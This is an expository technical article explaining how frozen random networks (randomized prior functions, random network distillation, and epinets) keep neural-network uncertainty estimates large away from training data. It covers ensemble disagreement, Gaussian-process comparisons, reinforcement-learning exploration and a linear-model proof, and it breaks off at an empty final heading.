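# Randomized prior functions and fixed random networks as a source of uncertainty away from training data

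## Why ensemble members can agree where they have no data

Randomized prior functions are a technique for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are, intended mainly to keep that estimate large on inputs unlike the training data. The usual method is to train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ, but the copies can agree even where they have no data. To address this, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposed adding to each network's output the output of a second network, whose random weights are never trained. Two later designs also use frozen random networks. Random-prior fitting trains a network to imitate one and uses the imitation error as its uncertainty estimate, while the epinet is a small add-on module with a frozen random part.

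### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty, or label noise) or because the predictor lacks information (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Even the best model of a fair coin can give only probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the model's parameters after training. A larger training set would reduce it.

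The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to tell apart for a coin of unknown bias. After many flips, half of them heads, the belief about the probability of heads narrows around one half, but the outcomes are still split between heads and tails. Only the width of that belief matters in deciding whether another flip is worth making. The distinction assumes a fixed set of input features, since Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap with one feature and become separable when a second is added. "More data" here means more labelled examples with the same features.

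A single network's output probabilities do not show whether its uncertainty comes from noise in the data or from a lack of data. They can also be high when the network is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two examples from the image classifier EfficientNet, which wrongly labelled one test photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and another "stone wall" with 88%. They note that the source of uncertainty may not matter if a system must answer at once. It matters when the system can refuse or delay an answer, or can choose which data to collect next.

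### Ensembles and disagreement

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the recipe for what is here called a plain ensemble. Take one architecture, make several copies (five by default), give each its own random starting weights, and train each on the whole dataset in its own shuffled order. For a regression problem, member $m$ outputs a predicted mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. With $M$ members, whose average prediction is $\mu_*(x)$, the variance of the combined prediction is

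$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x) + \left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2(x) - \mu_*^2(x)\right].$$

The first term is the members' average estimate of the label noise. The bracketed term is the variance of their predicted means at that input. It measures how much the members disagree and is the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Classifiers need a slightly different formula. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the averaged class probabilities and subtracts the average entropy of the members' probabilities. If every member gives two classes even odds, the result is zero because their predictions are identical. If half the members give one class a probability of 1 and the other half do the same for the other class, the result is the largest possible for two classes.

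The bootstrap, an older way to make ensemble members differ, trains each member on $N$ examples drawn with replacement from the original $N$. A given example appears at least once with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches 0.632 as $N$ grows, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for learners with no randomness of their own. For neural networks, they found that it made performance worse and that random starting weights and shuffling the data were enough in practice.

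The formula for an ensemble's variance doesn't measure distance from the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, makes this point and concludes that developers must test whether the members respond differently in unfamiliar regions. People use disagreement because they expect it to be small near the training data and large on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining networks helped most as inputs moved away from the points. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, call the usual justification "more intuitive than analytical".

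Several kinds of decision rest on that intuition:

- **Exploring.** In reinforcement learning an agent learns from the rewards its own actions bring. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, gave an agent an ensemble of networks that estimate future reward. At the start of each episode the agent picks one member at random and follows its estimates to the end. Where members disagree, different episodes try different things, and where they agree the behaviour settles.
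- **Abstaining.** *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning (2021)* trains five networks to predict a person's path. It compares the variance of the five predicted end points with a tuned threshold, and treats an input above the threshold as out-of-distribution.
- **Asking for help.** The same kind of threshold can send a case to a person, provided that the members differ on the cases where help is needed.

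Unwarranted agreement defeats all of these. The agent stops exploring too early, or the threshold never triggers.

### What Bayes' rule would give

Bayesian statistics supplies a standard for how large the uncertainty ought to be. A prior is a probability distribution over possible functions before any data arrive. The posterior is the distribution that Bayes' rule produces from the prior by giving more weight to functions that fit the data. A Gaussian process (GP) is a prior under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. This makes the posterior computable in closed form. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean and variance at a new input are

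$$m(x) = k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,y,$$

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

- $x$ is the new input.
- $X$ is the list of training inputs.
- $y$ is the vector of their labels.
- $k$ is the kernel, a function that gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs.
- $k(x,X)$ is the row of covariances between the new input and each training input, and $k(X,x)$ is the same row written as a column.
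- $K$ is the matrix of covariances among the training inputs themselves.
- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- $m(x)$ is the posterior mean, the best single prediction.
- $v(x)$ is the posterior variance of the underlying function, with the label noise left out.

The posterior variance at an input $x$ starts at its prior value, $k(x,x)$, and the data can only reduce it. Suppose there is a single training point, with a prior variance of 1 everywhere and a noise variance of 0.01. At the training point, the posterior variance is $1 - 1/1.01$, about 0.01. At an input whose prior covariance with that point is 0.5, it is $1 - 0.25/1.01$, about 0.75. At an input with covariance zero, it is still 1. The variance does not depend on the labels $y$, so a dataset whose labels are all zero leaves as much uncertainty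 as any other dataset at the same inputs. The kernel also determines which inputs are far from the data, namely those whose prior covariance with the data is small relative to their own prior variance.

GPs need much more computation as datasets grow, so researchers mostly use them as a reference on small problems. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison with wide networks, since Bayesian networks become GPs in the limit of infinite width. A plain ensemble has no explicit counterpart to the GP's prior variance, $k(x,x)$. Its variance away from the data comes only from the differences between members that remain after training.

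### How disagreement disappears

Training can remove that difference completely. Suppose the loss is a strictly convex function of the weights with one lowest point, as in linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent, run to convergence, reaches that point from every start, so all members become the same function and agree at every input, however far from the data. If the loss is convex but not strictly convex, it can have many lowest points, and members may stop at different ones. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues cite a counterexample from Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis in which every member reaches the same solution.

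The bootstrap helps only as far as the labels vary. If the labels contain no noise and a straight line fits them exactly, any resample with enough distinct points gives the same line. Osband and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that bootstrap sampling has no mechanism for uncertainty that does not come from the observed data.

Deep networks have non-convex losses, but weight decay can produce a similar effect in part of the network. Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights $\theta$ to the squared error:

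$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the network's prediction for example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Consider a neuron that outputs zero on every training input and switches on only beyond them. The weight connecting it to the output has no effect on the training predictions, so the squared error is the same whatever its value. Only the penalty acts on this weight, and it pulls the weight to zero in every member. Beyond the data, where the neuron could have made the members differ, it contributes nothing. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues call weights of this sort "extrapolation parameters": they leave the fit to the data unchanged but can alter new predictions.

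In Bayesian terms, minimising the penalised loss finds a most probable setting of the weights under a normal prior centred on zero. Repeating the search from several seeds finds most probable settings rather than samples from the posterior, and in a direction that only the prior constrains, the most probable value is always zero. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues therefore argue that ensemble members may overfit without the penalty but may lose their diversity with it. They propose pulling each member towards its own random starting weights instead of towards zero. This keeps a separate random element in each member's loss and is closely related to adding a frozen network.

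Members can also agree because they rely on the same features, which can happen when they share an architecture and training labels. For example, several classifiers that separate ripe from unripe fruit might all use colour. Shown a red ball, they may all label it ripe, and the ensemble would then report low uncertainty about a kind of object absent from its training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* makes the general point that highly correlated members produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. A related failure is feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same internal features as familiar ones.

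Network size may also contribute. Kirsch trained ensembles of increasingly wide networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that disagreement fell as width increased, while accuracy stayed stable. Disagreement also fell on other datasets. Even so, the wider networks' uncertainty was slightly better at distinguishing digits from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The drop is acceptable for ranking inputs by familiarity, since the ordering held up, but it causes problems for anyone who has fixed a threshold in advance. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already averages many smaller models internally, though he allows that other explanations could fit the results.

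If a reinforcement learning agent has received a reward of zero at every step so far, every ensemble member trains only on zeros, even when the data are resampled for each member. Osband and colleagues point out that the ensemble may then learn to predict zero in all states, including those the agent has never visited. When all the predictions are equal, the agent has no reason to visit new states. Exploration matters most when rewards are rare, which is also when the agent's data are most likely to be all zeros. The GP variance does not shrink in this way because it does not depend on the labels.

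### What random starting weights leave behind

Different random seeds can still make ensemble members disagree away from the training data. For example, a neuron may be inactive on every training input. Without weight decay, training doesn't change its outgoing weight, so the weight keeps its random starting value, which differs between members. The members' predictions then diverge on inputs that activate the neuron. More generally, training may not erase the starting weights in directions that the data don't constrain.

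*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel (2022)* identifies two sources of noise from initialization in the predictions of wide trained ensembles, and finds that parts of this description still hold for ordinary nonlinear training. It also suggests that removing some of this noise can improve out-of-distribution detection, so more variation is not necessarily better. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection (2022)* treats the members as samples from different peaks of the posterior, which allows more varied predictions than approximations built around a single peak.

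Developers set the scale of the starting weights so that training works well, and this leftover variation away from the data is a by-product of that choice, not a deliberate statement of uncertainty. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference (2025)* describes plain ensembles as keeping their members functionally diverse "with no strong guarantee". Osband and colleagues argue that the starting weights act both as a prior and as the point from which optimization begins. A second random network that training cannot alter may separate these roles.

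Ensemble members could still agree away from the training data even if each contains a frozen random network. The trainable part of each member has to cancel the frozen function at the training points so that their sum fits the labels. Because the trainable part generalizes, it could also cancel the frozen function well beyond those points. Whether it does may depend on the architecture, the training procedure, and how large the frozen function's outputs are. This leaves open whether a fixed random network keeps uncertainty high far from the training data, and under what assumptions, including what counts as "far".

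## Three ways to use a fixed random network

Randomized prior functions, random-prior fitting and the epinet use the fixed random network at different points in the calculation. All three rely on training to cancel or match the network's output on the training inputs, but not everywhere else.

### Randomized prior functions

In their 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues build each member $k$ of an ensemble of $K$ as follows:

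1. Draw a network $p_k$ with random weights and freeze it.
2. Make a perturbed copy of the data, by adding random noise to the labels or by bootstrap resampling.
3. Draw another network $f_k$ with ordinary random starting weights, and train it so that the sum $g_k(x) = f_k(x) + \alpha\,p_k(x)$ fits the perturbed data. The number $\alpha$ is the prior scale.
4. Keep both networks, since every later prediction is their sum.

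For regression, step 3 minimises

$$\sum_i \big(\tilde y_{i,k} - f_k(x_i) - \alpha\,p_k(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\|\theta_k\|^2,$$

where $\tilde y_{i,k}$ is member $k$'s perturbed label for example $i$, $\theta_k$ is the vector of weights in $f_k$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an optional weight penalty. Only $\theta_k$ changes during training. With squared error, this amounts to subtracting $\alpha\,p_k(x_i)$ from each label and training an ordinary network on what remains.

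Each member's output is the sum $g_k(x)$. As in a plain ensemble, the prediction is the average of these outputs and the epistemic uncertainty is their variance. The spread of the trainable parts $f_k$ alone would be a misleading measure of uncertainty. On the training data, each $f_k$ has to cancel a different random function, so the trainable parts differ there even when the sums agree.

The perturbation in step 2 accounts for noisy labels. If every member were trained on the same labels and could fit them exactly, all members would agree at each training input, even though one noisy label does not determine the true value there. Gaussian noise added to the labels should have the same variance as the label noise. Osband and colleagues used the bootstrap for their agents instead, so that the amount of noise could vary from state to state. For linear models with Gaussian noise and a suitable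 penalty, the whole procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

#### Why the random function survives away from the data

A linear example shows the cancellation. Each input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, and the only training example is $(1, 0)$, with label 0.5. Member A's frozen function is $0.8x_1 - 1.2x_2$ and member B's is $-0.4x_1 + 0.7x_2$. Both trainable parts start at zero and the prior scale is 1. Because $x_2$ is zero in the training example, gradient descent never changes the trainable weight on $x_2$. It moves the trainable weight on $x_1$ to $-0.3$ in member A and to $0.9$ in member B, and both members then predict 0.5 at $(1, 0)$. At $(0, 1)$ they predict $-1.2$ and $0.7$, the values of their frozen functions. Without those functions, both would predict zero there.

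Weight decay no longer makes the ensemble members agree away from the training data, because it shrinks only the trainable part of each member and leaves the random function unchanged.

A neural network generalizes from its training points, so the cancellation can spread further than it does in the linear example. Suppose the trainable part gives a new input $x_*$ the same output as a training input $x_1$ with label $y$. Ignoring label noise, member $k$ has learned $f_k(x_1) = y - \alpha\,p_k(x_1)$, and its prediction at the new input is

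$$g_k(x_*) = y + \alpha\,\big[p_k(x_*) - p_k(x_1)\big].$$

The members still disagree if the frozen networks give the two inputs different values. If the frozen networks also give both inputs the same value, the disagreement disappears. It can also disappear when the trainable part correctly extrapolates $-\alpha\,p_k$ to inputs it has not seen. This is easier when the frozen function varies slowly, so its architecture and starting weights are design choices.

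Osband and colleagues illustrate the benefit with eleven inputs evenly spaced from $-1$ to $1$, all labelled 0 except the rightmost, which is labelled 5. A plain ensemble of small networks fitted these points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble showed wide uncertainty to the right of the data. Ordinary resampling would leave the point labelled 5 out of about 35% of the training sets, so the members' predictions differ there. To the left, where all nearby labels are 0, resampling changed nothing and the uncertainty was close to zero.

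A frozen network in each member supplies the missing uncertainty on the left. The anchoring method of Pearce and colleagues also supplies it, using a penalty that pulls each member's weights toward their own random starting values. The two methods are equivalent for linear models. For large networks, Osband and colleagues favour the frozen network because it acts directly on the output, while a penalty on the weights may have little control over the output.

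#### The prior scale

The prior scale $\alpha$ sets how large the disagreement is before any data arrive. Multiplying $\alpha$ by 3 multiplies the initial variance by 9. If the labels are in the thousands and the frozen networks output values around 1, a prior scale of 1 gives uncertainty that is negligible relative to the labels. Training error is little help in choosing $\alpha$, because a flexible trainable network can fit the data at many scales.

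Osband and colleagues chose $\alpha = 10$ by grid search for a family of exploration problems in which an agent moves through a grid. Their ensemble had 20 members with 20 hidden units each. On a different task, swinging a pole upright, they found that a small scale led the agent to settle early on standing still. With a large scale, the prior's effect took longer to "wash away", so the agent learned more slowly. The paper leaves open which kinds of prior function suit reinforcement learning, and whether a system could learn a good one from other tasks.

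#### Use in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the training labels depend partly on the network's own predictions. A Q-network estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its target is the reward the agent has just received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. The frozen function has to appear in both the estimate and the target, which gives this loss for one member on one step:

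$$\Big(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'}\,(f_{\theta^-} + p)(s'_t, a') - (f_\theta + p)(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $s'_t$ is the next state, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\theta^-$ is a separate set of weights for computing the target. The prior scale is part of $p$. Each member uses its own frozen function and its own targets, and each step of experience has a 50% chance of entering a given member's training data.

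As a result, the ensemble members can assign different values to an unvisited state even when the agent has only ever received zero reward. Random values average to about zero, but the largest of several averages above zero, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. Some member will therefore tend to rate an unvisited state highly enough to be worth visiting, and the agent goes there when it follows that member for an episode.

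Like an ensemble, this method requires training $K$ networks, which can be done in parallel. It also requires a forward pass through each frozen network, but no gradient. For the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Osband and colleagues reduced the computation by sharing the image-processing layers between members.

### Random-prior fitting

Random-prior fitting produces an uncertainty estimate without making a prediction for the task, so a separate network has to do the task itself. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced the version used for exploration, RND. It works as follows:

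1. Draw a network $f$ that turns each input into a list of $M$ random-looking numbers, and freeze it. This is the target network.
2. Draw a predictor network $h$ with the same number of outputs.
3. Train $h$ on the training inputs to minimise $\|h(x) - f(x)\|^2$, ignoring the labels.
4. At a new input, compute the same squared error and treat it as the uncertainty.

The symbol $f$ refers here to the frozen network, whereas in randomized prior functions $f_k$ was the trainable one.

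An RND agent adds its predictor's error to the reward from its environment, so it earns a bonus for reaching states where that error is large. The predictor trains on the states the agent visits, so the bonus for a state shrinks as the agent revisits it.

Earlier exploration methods often rewarded an agent for its error in predicting the next observation. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because no amount of experience makes static predictable. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so its output has no such randomness.

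Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

- The predictor has seen few similar inputs.
- The target is random.
- The predictor lacks the information or the capacity to represent the target.
- Optimization has failed to find a good fit.

The predictor's error is a useful novelty signal only when it comes from a lack of similar training inputs. Freezing the target removes error from randomness in the target, and choosing a predictor that can represent the target removes error from limited capacity, but failed optimization can still cause error.

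#### Why the predictor has extra layers

Ciosek and colleagues (2020) developed random-prior fitting as an uncertainty estimate for supervised learning. They give the predictor more layers than the target, which makes it easier to fit the target closely on the training inputs. A predictor with the target's exact architecture could in principle copy it, but gradient descent starts from different weights and may not find the copy. Without the extra layers, some error could remain on familiar inputs regardless of the amount of training data, and the method would count that error as epistemic uncertainty.

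The signal would also disappear if the predictor copied the target on every possible input, because the error would be zero everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested whether this happens by training predictors on handwritten digits. Each training set mixed zeros with one other digit, and they varied the share of that digit while keeping the total number of images fixed. The error on new images of the digit fell as its number of training examples rose, which suggests that gradient descent does not usually find a predictor that copies the target everywhere.

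That experiment is small, and longer training can behave differently. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND. Over time the predictor adapts so well that the bonus disappears, and the random network needs to be initialized properly.

#### Scaling the inputs

Unlike a trainable network, a frozen one cannot adjust to inputs on an unusual scale. Without normalization, the target's outputs may hardly vary between inputs and so carry little information about them. For both the target and the predictor, Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each input dimension, divide by a running standard deviation, and clip the result to between $-5$ and $5$. They initialize these statistics by briefly running an agent that takes random actions. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its accumulated returns, since the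 bonus's size varies greatly between environments and over time.

The target and predictor can process their inputs differently. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) applies the method to pairs of states and actions from a fixed log of past behaviour. Its predictor multiplies features of the state and the action together in the first layer. In the frozen target, the state sets a scale and a shift for the features in the next-to-last layer.

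#### The estimator with several random networks

With one random network and one output, the target and predictor may happen to give the same value at an unfamiliar input, and the error there would be zero by chance. Ciosek and colleagues average over $B$ random networks, each with its own predictor and $M$ outputs. For network $i$, the mean squared error at input $x$ is

$$e_i(x) = \frac{1}{M}\|f_i(x) - h_i(x)\|^2,$$

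and the uncertainty estimate is

$$u(x) = \bar e(x) + \beta\,s(x) - \sigma^2.$$

- $\bar e(x)$ is the average of the $B$ errors.
- $s(x)$ is their sample standard deviation.
- $\beta$ sets how much to add for having drawn only a few random networks.
- $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, which comes off because the estimate is meant to cover only epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the errors for three random networks at an unfamiliar input are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Their average is 0.40 and their sample standard deviation is 0.10. With $\beta = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the estimate is 0.49. At a familiar input with errors of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.014, the same calculation gives 0.004. A variance cannot be negative, so an implementation should replace any negative result with zero. Ciosek and colleagues prove that the estimate is conservative, meaning that in expectation it is never smaller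 than the posterior variance under the prior that the random networks define.

### What happens when every label is zero

Random-prior fitting looks quite different from an ensemble, but Burda and colleagues show that it is closely related to randomized prior functions. Consider one ensemble member with frozen function $p$, trainable part $f$ and a prior scale of 1. If every label is zero and nothing perturbs the data, training minimises

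$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i) + p(x_i)\big)^2.$$

The trainable part therefore learns $-p$ on the training inputs. If $h = -f$, the loss becomes $\sum_i (p(x_i) - h(x_i))^2$, which is the loss for training $h$ to imitate $p$. The member's prediction, $f(x) + p(x)$, equals $p(x) - h(x)$, so its square is the imitation error.

For example, if $p$ is 0.7 at a training input, $f$ learns $-0.7$ and the member predicts 0. At an unfamiliar input, $p$ might be $-1.1$ and $f$ $-0.2$, so the member predicts $-1.3$ and the squared imitation error is 1.69.

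Each of the $M$ outputs in random-prior fitting then corresponds to an ensemble member trained to predict zero. Burda and colleagues assume that the members' predictions average to zero, in which case the average of the squared predictions equals their variance. But the members share most of their weights, so $M$ outputs may provide less information than $M$ separately trained networks.

Replacing the labels with zeros would not change a Gaussian process's posterior variance, which depends only on where the training inputs are. A neural network, however, can learn from the labels which features of an input matter. Randomized prior functions train on the labels and can benefit from this, while the predictor in random-prior fitting has no information about the task. The equivalence also leaves out label noise. If each ensemble member were trained on zeros plus its own Gaussian noise, the corresponding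 predictor would be fitted to a noisy version of the frozen function.

### The epinet

Ensembles take a lot of computation when the network is large. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proposes keeping one large network and adding a small module, the epinet, that can produce many different predictions from it.

An epistemic neural network consists of a function $f_\theta(x, z)$ with trainable parameters $\theta$ and a reference distribution $P_Z$. The extra input $z$, called the epistemic index, is drawn at random from $P_Z$. If the output changes with $z$ while $x$ stays fixed, the variation represents uncertainty that more data might remove. This broader class of models includes ordinary ensembles, where $z$ is a random whole number from 1 to $K$ that selects a member.

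For a classifier, a function called softmax turns the output scores into class probabilities. The probability of labels $y_1, \dots, y_\tau$ for several inputs together is

$$\hat P(y_{1:\tau}) = \int P_Z(dz) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t, z)\big)_{y_t}.$$

The model multiplies the labels' probabilities for each value of $z$, then averages over $z$. This order lets it represent dependence between labels. Suppose two people will label a drawing, and two models both give even odds of "rabbit" or "duck" for a single label. In one model, every $z$ gives even odds, so each of the four possible pairs of labels has a probability of 0.25, and the first label doesn't help predict the second. In the other, half the values of $z$ give "rabbit" with certainty and the other half give "duck", so the two labels always match.

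Bayesian neural networks, which place a probability distribution over their weights, are also epistemic neural networks, but the reverse is not true. Osband, Wen and colleagues give the example of a linear model $\theta^\top x$ with a random constant added to its output. No choice of the weights $\theta$ reproduces that constant, because $\theta^\top x$ is always zero at $x = 0$.

#### The architecture

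Let $\mu_\zeta(x)$ be the output of the base network, with weights $\zeta$, and let $\phi_\zeta(x)$ be features taken from inside it, such as its last hidden layer. The epinet adds a term to the output:

$$f_\theta(x, z) = \mu_\zeta(x) + \sigma^L_\eta(\tilde x, z) + \sigma^P(\tilde x, z), \qquad \tilde x = \mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)].$$

The learnable part $\sigma^L_\eta$ has weights $\eta$, and the prior part $\sigma^P$ is a fixed random network. The index $z$ is a vector of $D_Z$ independent standard normal numbers.

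The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, which treats the features as constants when computing gradients. The epinet can therefore use the base network's features without sending gradients back through them. The base network still learns through its own output $\mu_\zeta(x)$, unless it is frozen. Osband, Wen and colleagues found that training with the stop-gradient more reliably produced models that performed well on new data.

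The learnable part is a small network that receives the features and the index together and returns a table with $D_Z$ rows and one column per class. Multiplying by the index gives one score per class:

$$\sigma^L_\eta(\tilde x, z) = \mathrm{mlp}_\eta([\tilde x, z])^\top z.$$

The prior part can be a set of $D_Z$ tiny frozen networks $p^1, \dots, p^{D_Z}$, combined with the index as weights:

$$\sigma^P = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{D_Z} p^i(x)\,z_i.$$

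An index with 1 in its first position and 0 elsewhere would select the first tiny network. A normal draw mixes all of them, so a few frozen networks can generate an unlimited number of random functions. Before training, the learnable part outputs values near zero, so the variance of a class score over $z$ is roughly $\alpha^2 \sum_i p^i(x)^2$, with $p^i(x)$ taken for that class. At a well-covered training input, the $i$-th row of the learnable table should come close to $-\alpha\,p^i(x)$, which cancels the variation. Randomized prior functions rely on the same cancellation, and here one small network performs it for all values of $z$.

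#### Training and hyperparameters

Each training step draws a batch of examples and several values of $z$, then reduces the ordinary classification loss, plus a weight penalty, over every pairing of an example with a value of $z$. The loss scores one label at a time, but for each value of $z$ the network has to fit the labels alongside a different random function. In a simplified linear version of the method, the predictions approach the exact Bayesian posterior as $D_Z$ grows.

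If the labels are noisy, the developer may also need to perturb the training data, as in an ensemble. The developer assigns each training example $i$ a random vector $c_i$ of length 1 and skips the example for any index $z$ where $c_i^\top z$ falls below a threshold. Because $c_i^\top z$ has a standard normal distribution, the threshold determines what fraction of examples an index skips. A given index always skips the same examples, much like an ensemble member trained on its own bootstrap sample. For regression, one version instead adds $\sigma c_i^\top z$ to the label, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The main classification experiments did not use these perturbations.

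Osband, Wen and colleagues used the following settings:

| | Small synthetic problems | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | Two hidden layers of 50 units, trained together with the epinet | Pretrained ResNet image classifier, frozen |
| Index dimension $D_Z$ | 8 | 30 |
| Learnable part | Two hidden layers of 15 units | One hidden layer of 50 units |
| Fixed part | 8 networks, each with two hidden layers of 5 units | A random copy of the learnable architecture, plus 30 small convolutional networks |
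| Prior scale | Adjusted for the amount of data and noise | 1 for both components |
| Index draws per training step | 8 | 5 |

In the ImageNet version, the convolutional networks take the image itself as input. The ResNet may give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one. The learnable part receives only those features, so it cannot distinguish the two images, but the convolutional networks may still produce different outputs for them. The result may then vary with $z$ on the unfamiliar image even though training has removed the variation on the familiar one.

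Performance remains sensitive to the prior scale. On the synthetic problems, joint predictions got worse when the scale was too small or too large. On ImageNet, performance fell quickly when it was too large. Increasing $D_Z$ improved joint predictions in both settings.

#### Cost compared with an ensemble

An ensemble of 100 networks needs 100 training runs and 100 forward passes per input. The epinet needs only one forward pass through the base network per input, because it can reuse the base network's output and features for every draw of $z$. On ImageNet, the base network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. Osband, Wen and colleagues trained the ResNet for 90 passes through the data and the epinet for 9 more. They used 1,000 draws of $z$ for each prediction, which took less than half of the total computation. Using fewer draws reduces computation but makes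 predictions less accurate when they are scored on several labels together.

### The designs compared

The main practical differences are in what the developer has to train and whether the labels influence the uncertainty.

| | Randomized prior functions | Random-prior fitting | Epinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable part | $K$ networks | One predictor per random network, plus a separate network for the task | One small module, and the base network unless it is already trained |
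| Fixed part | One random network per member | The target networks | A random network, or several tiny ones, inside the module |
| Do labels matter? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty estimate | Variance of the $K$ sums | Squared imitation error, with adjustments for few draws and for noise | Variation of the output over draws of $z$ |
| Main cost | $K$ training runs and $K$ predictions per input | $B$ extra training runs; $B$ can be 1 | One base prediction plus many passes through the small module |

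## Proofs for linear models

When the model is linear, an ensemble with frozen random functions can reproduce the Bayesian posterior exactly. Osband and colleagues state this result as Lemma 3 of their 2018 paper, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The model only has to be linear in its trained weights, meaning that the prediction is $f_\theta(x) = x^\top\theta$, where $x$ is a list of features. These can be complicated functions of the raw input, such as the outputs of a frozen hidden layer, as long as training changes only $\theta$.

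### The lemma and its proof

Suppose each label is $y_i = x_i^\top\theta + \epsilon_i$, with independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Before any data arrive, the weights have a normal prior with mean $\bar\theta$ and covariance $\sigma_0^2 I$. Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and $y$ for the vector of labels. The posterior is then also normal, with covariance $S$ and mean $m$:

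$$S = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = S\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\bar\theta\right).$$

Each ensemble member draws its own noisy labels $\tilde y_i \sim N(y_i, \sigma^2)$ and its own weights $\tilde\theta \sim N(\bar\theta, \sigma_0^2 I)$ from the prior. By the lemma, the member can then train in either of two ways, and the result is an exact sample from the posterior. It can penalize the distance between its weights and the sampled weights (anchoring):

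$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \sum_i (\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2.$$

Or it can freeze the sampled function $x^\top\tilde\theta$ and train an additional set of weights $w$ with ordinary weight decay (frozen function):

$$\theta^* = \tilde\theta + \arg\min_w\; \sum_i (\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\tilde\theta - x_i^\top w)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\|w\|^2.$$

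The penalty strength is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Osband and colleagues write the prior variance as $\lambda$, so their penalty strength is $\sigma^2/\lambda$.

To prove the anchoring version, set the gradient of the loss to zero and solve for the weights:

$$\theta^* = S\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top\tilde y + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\tilde\theta\right).$$

This is a linear function of normal variables, so $\theta^*$ is normal, and only its mean and covariance remain to be checked. The noisy labels average to $y$ and the sampled weights average to $\bar\theta$, which makes the mean equal to $m$. The two sources of randomness are independent, so their covariances add:

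$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta^*) = S\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^4}X^\top(\sigma^2 I)X + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^4}(\sigma_0^2 I)\right)S = S\,S^{-1}S = S.$$

The frozen-function version follows because substituting $\theta = \tilde\theta + w$ turns the anchoring loss into the frozen-function loss, term by term. Both problems therefore have the same solution.

In the covariance calculation, the noisy labels contribute the term $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ and the sampled weights contribute $I/\sigma_0^2$. An ensemble that omits either source of randomness has too little variance.

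### An example with two weights

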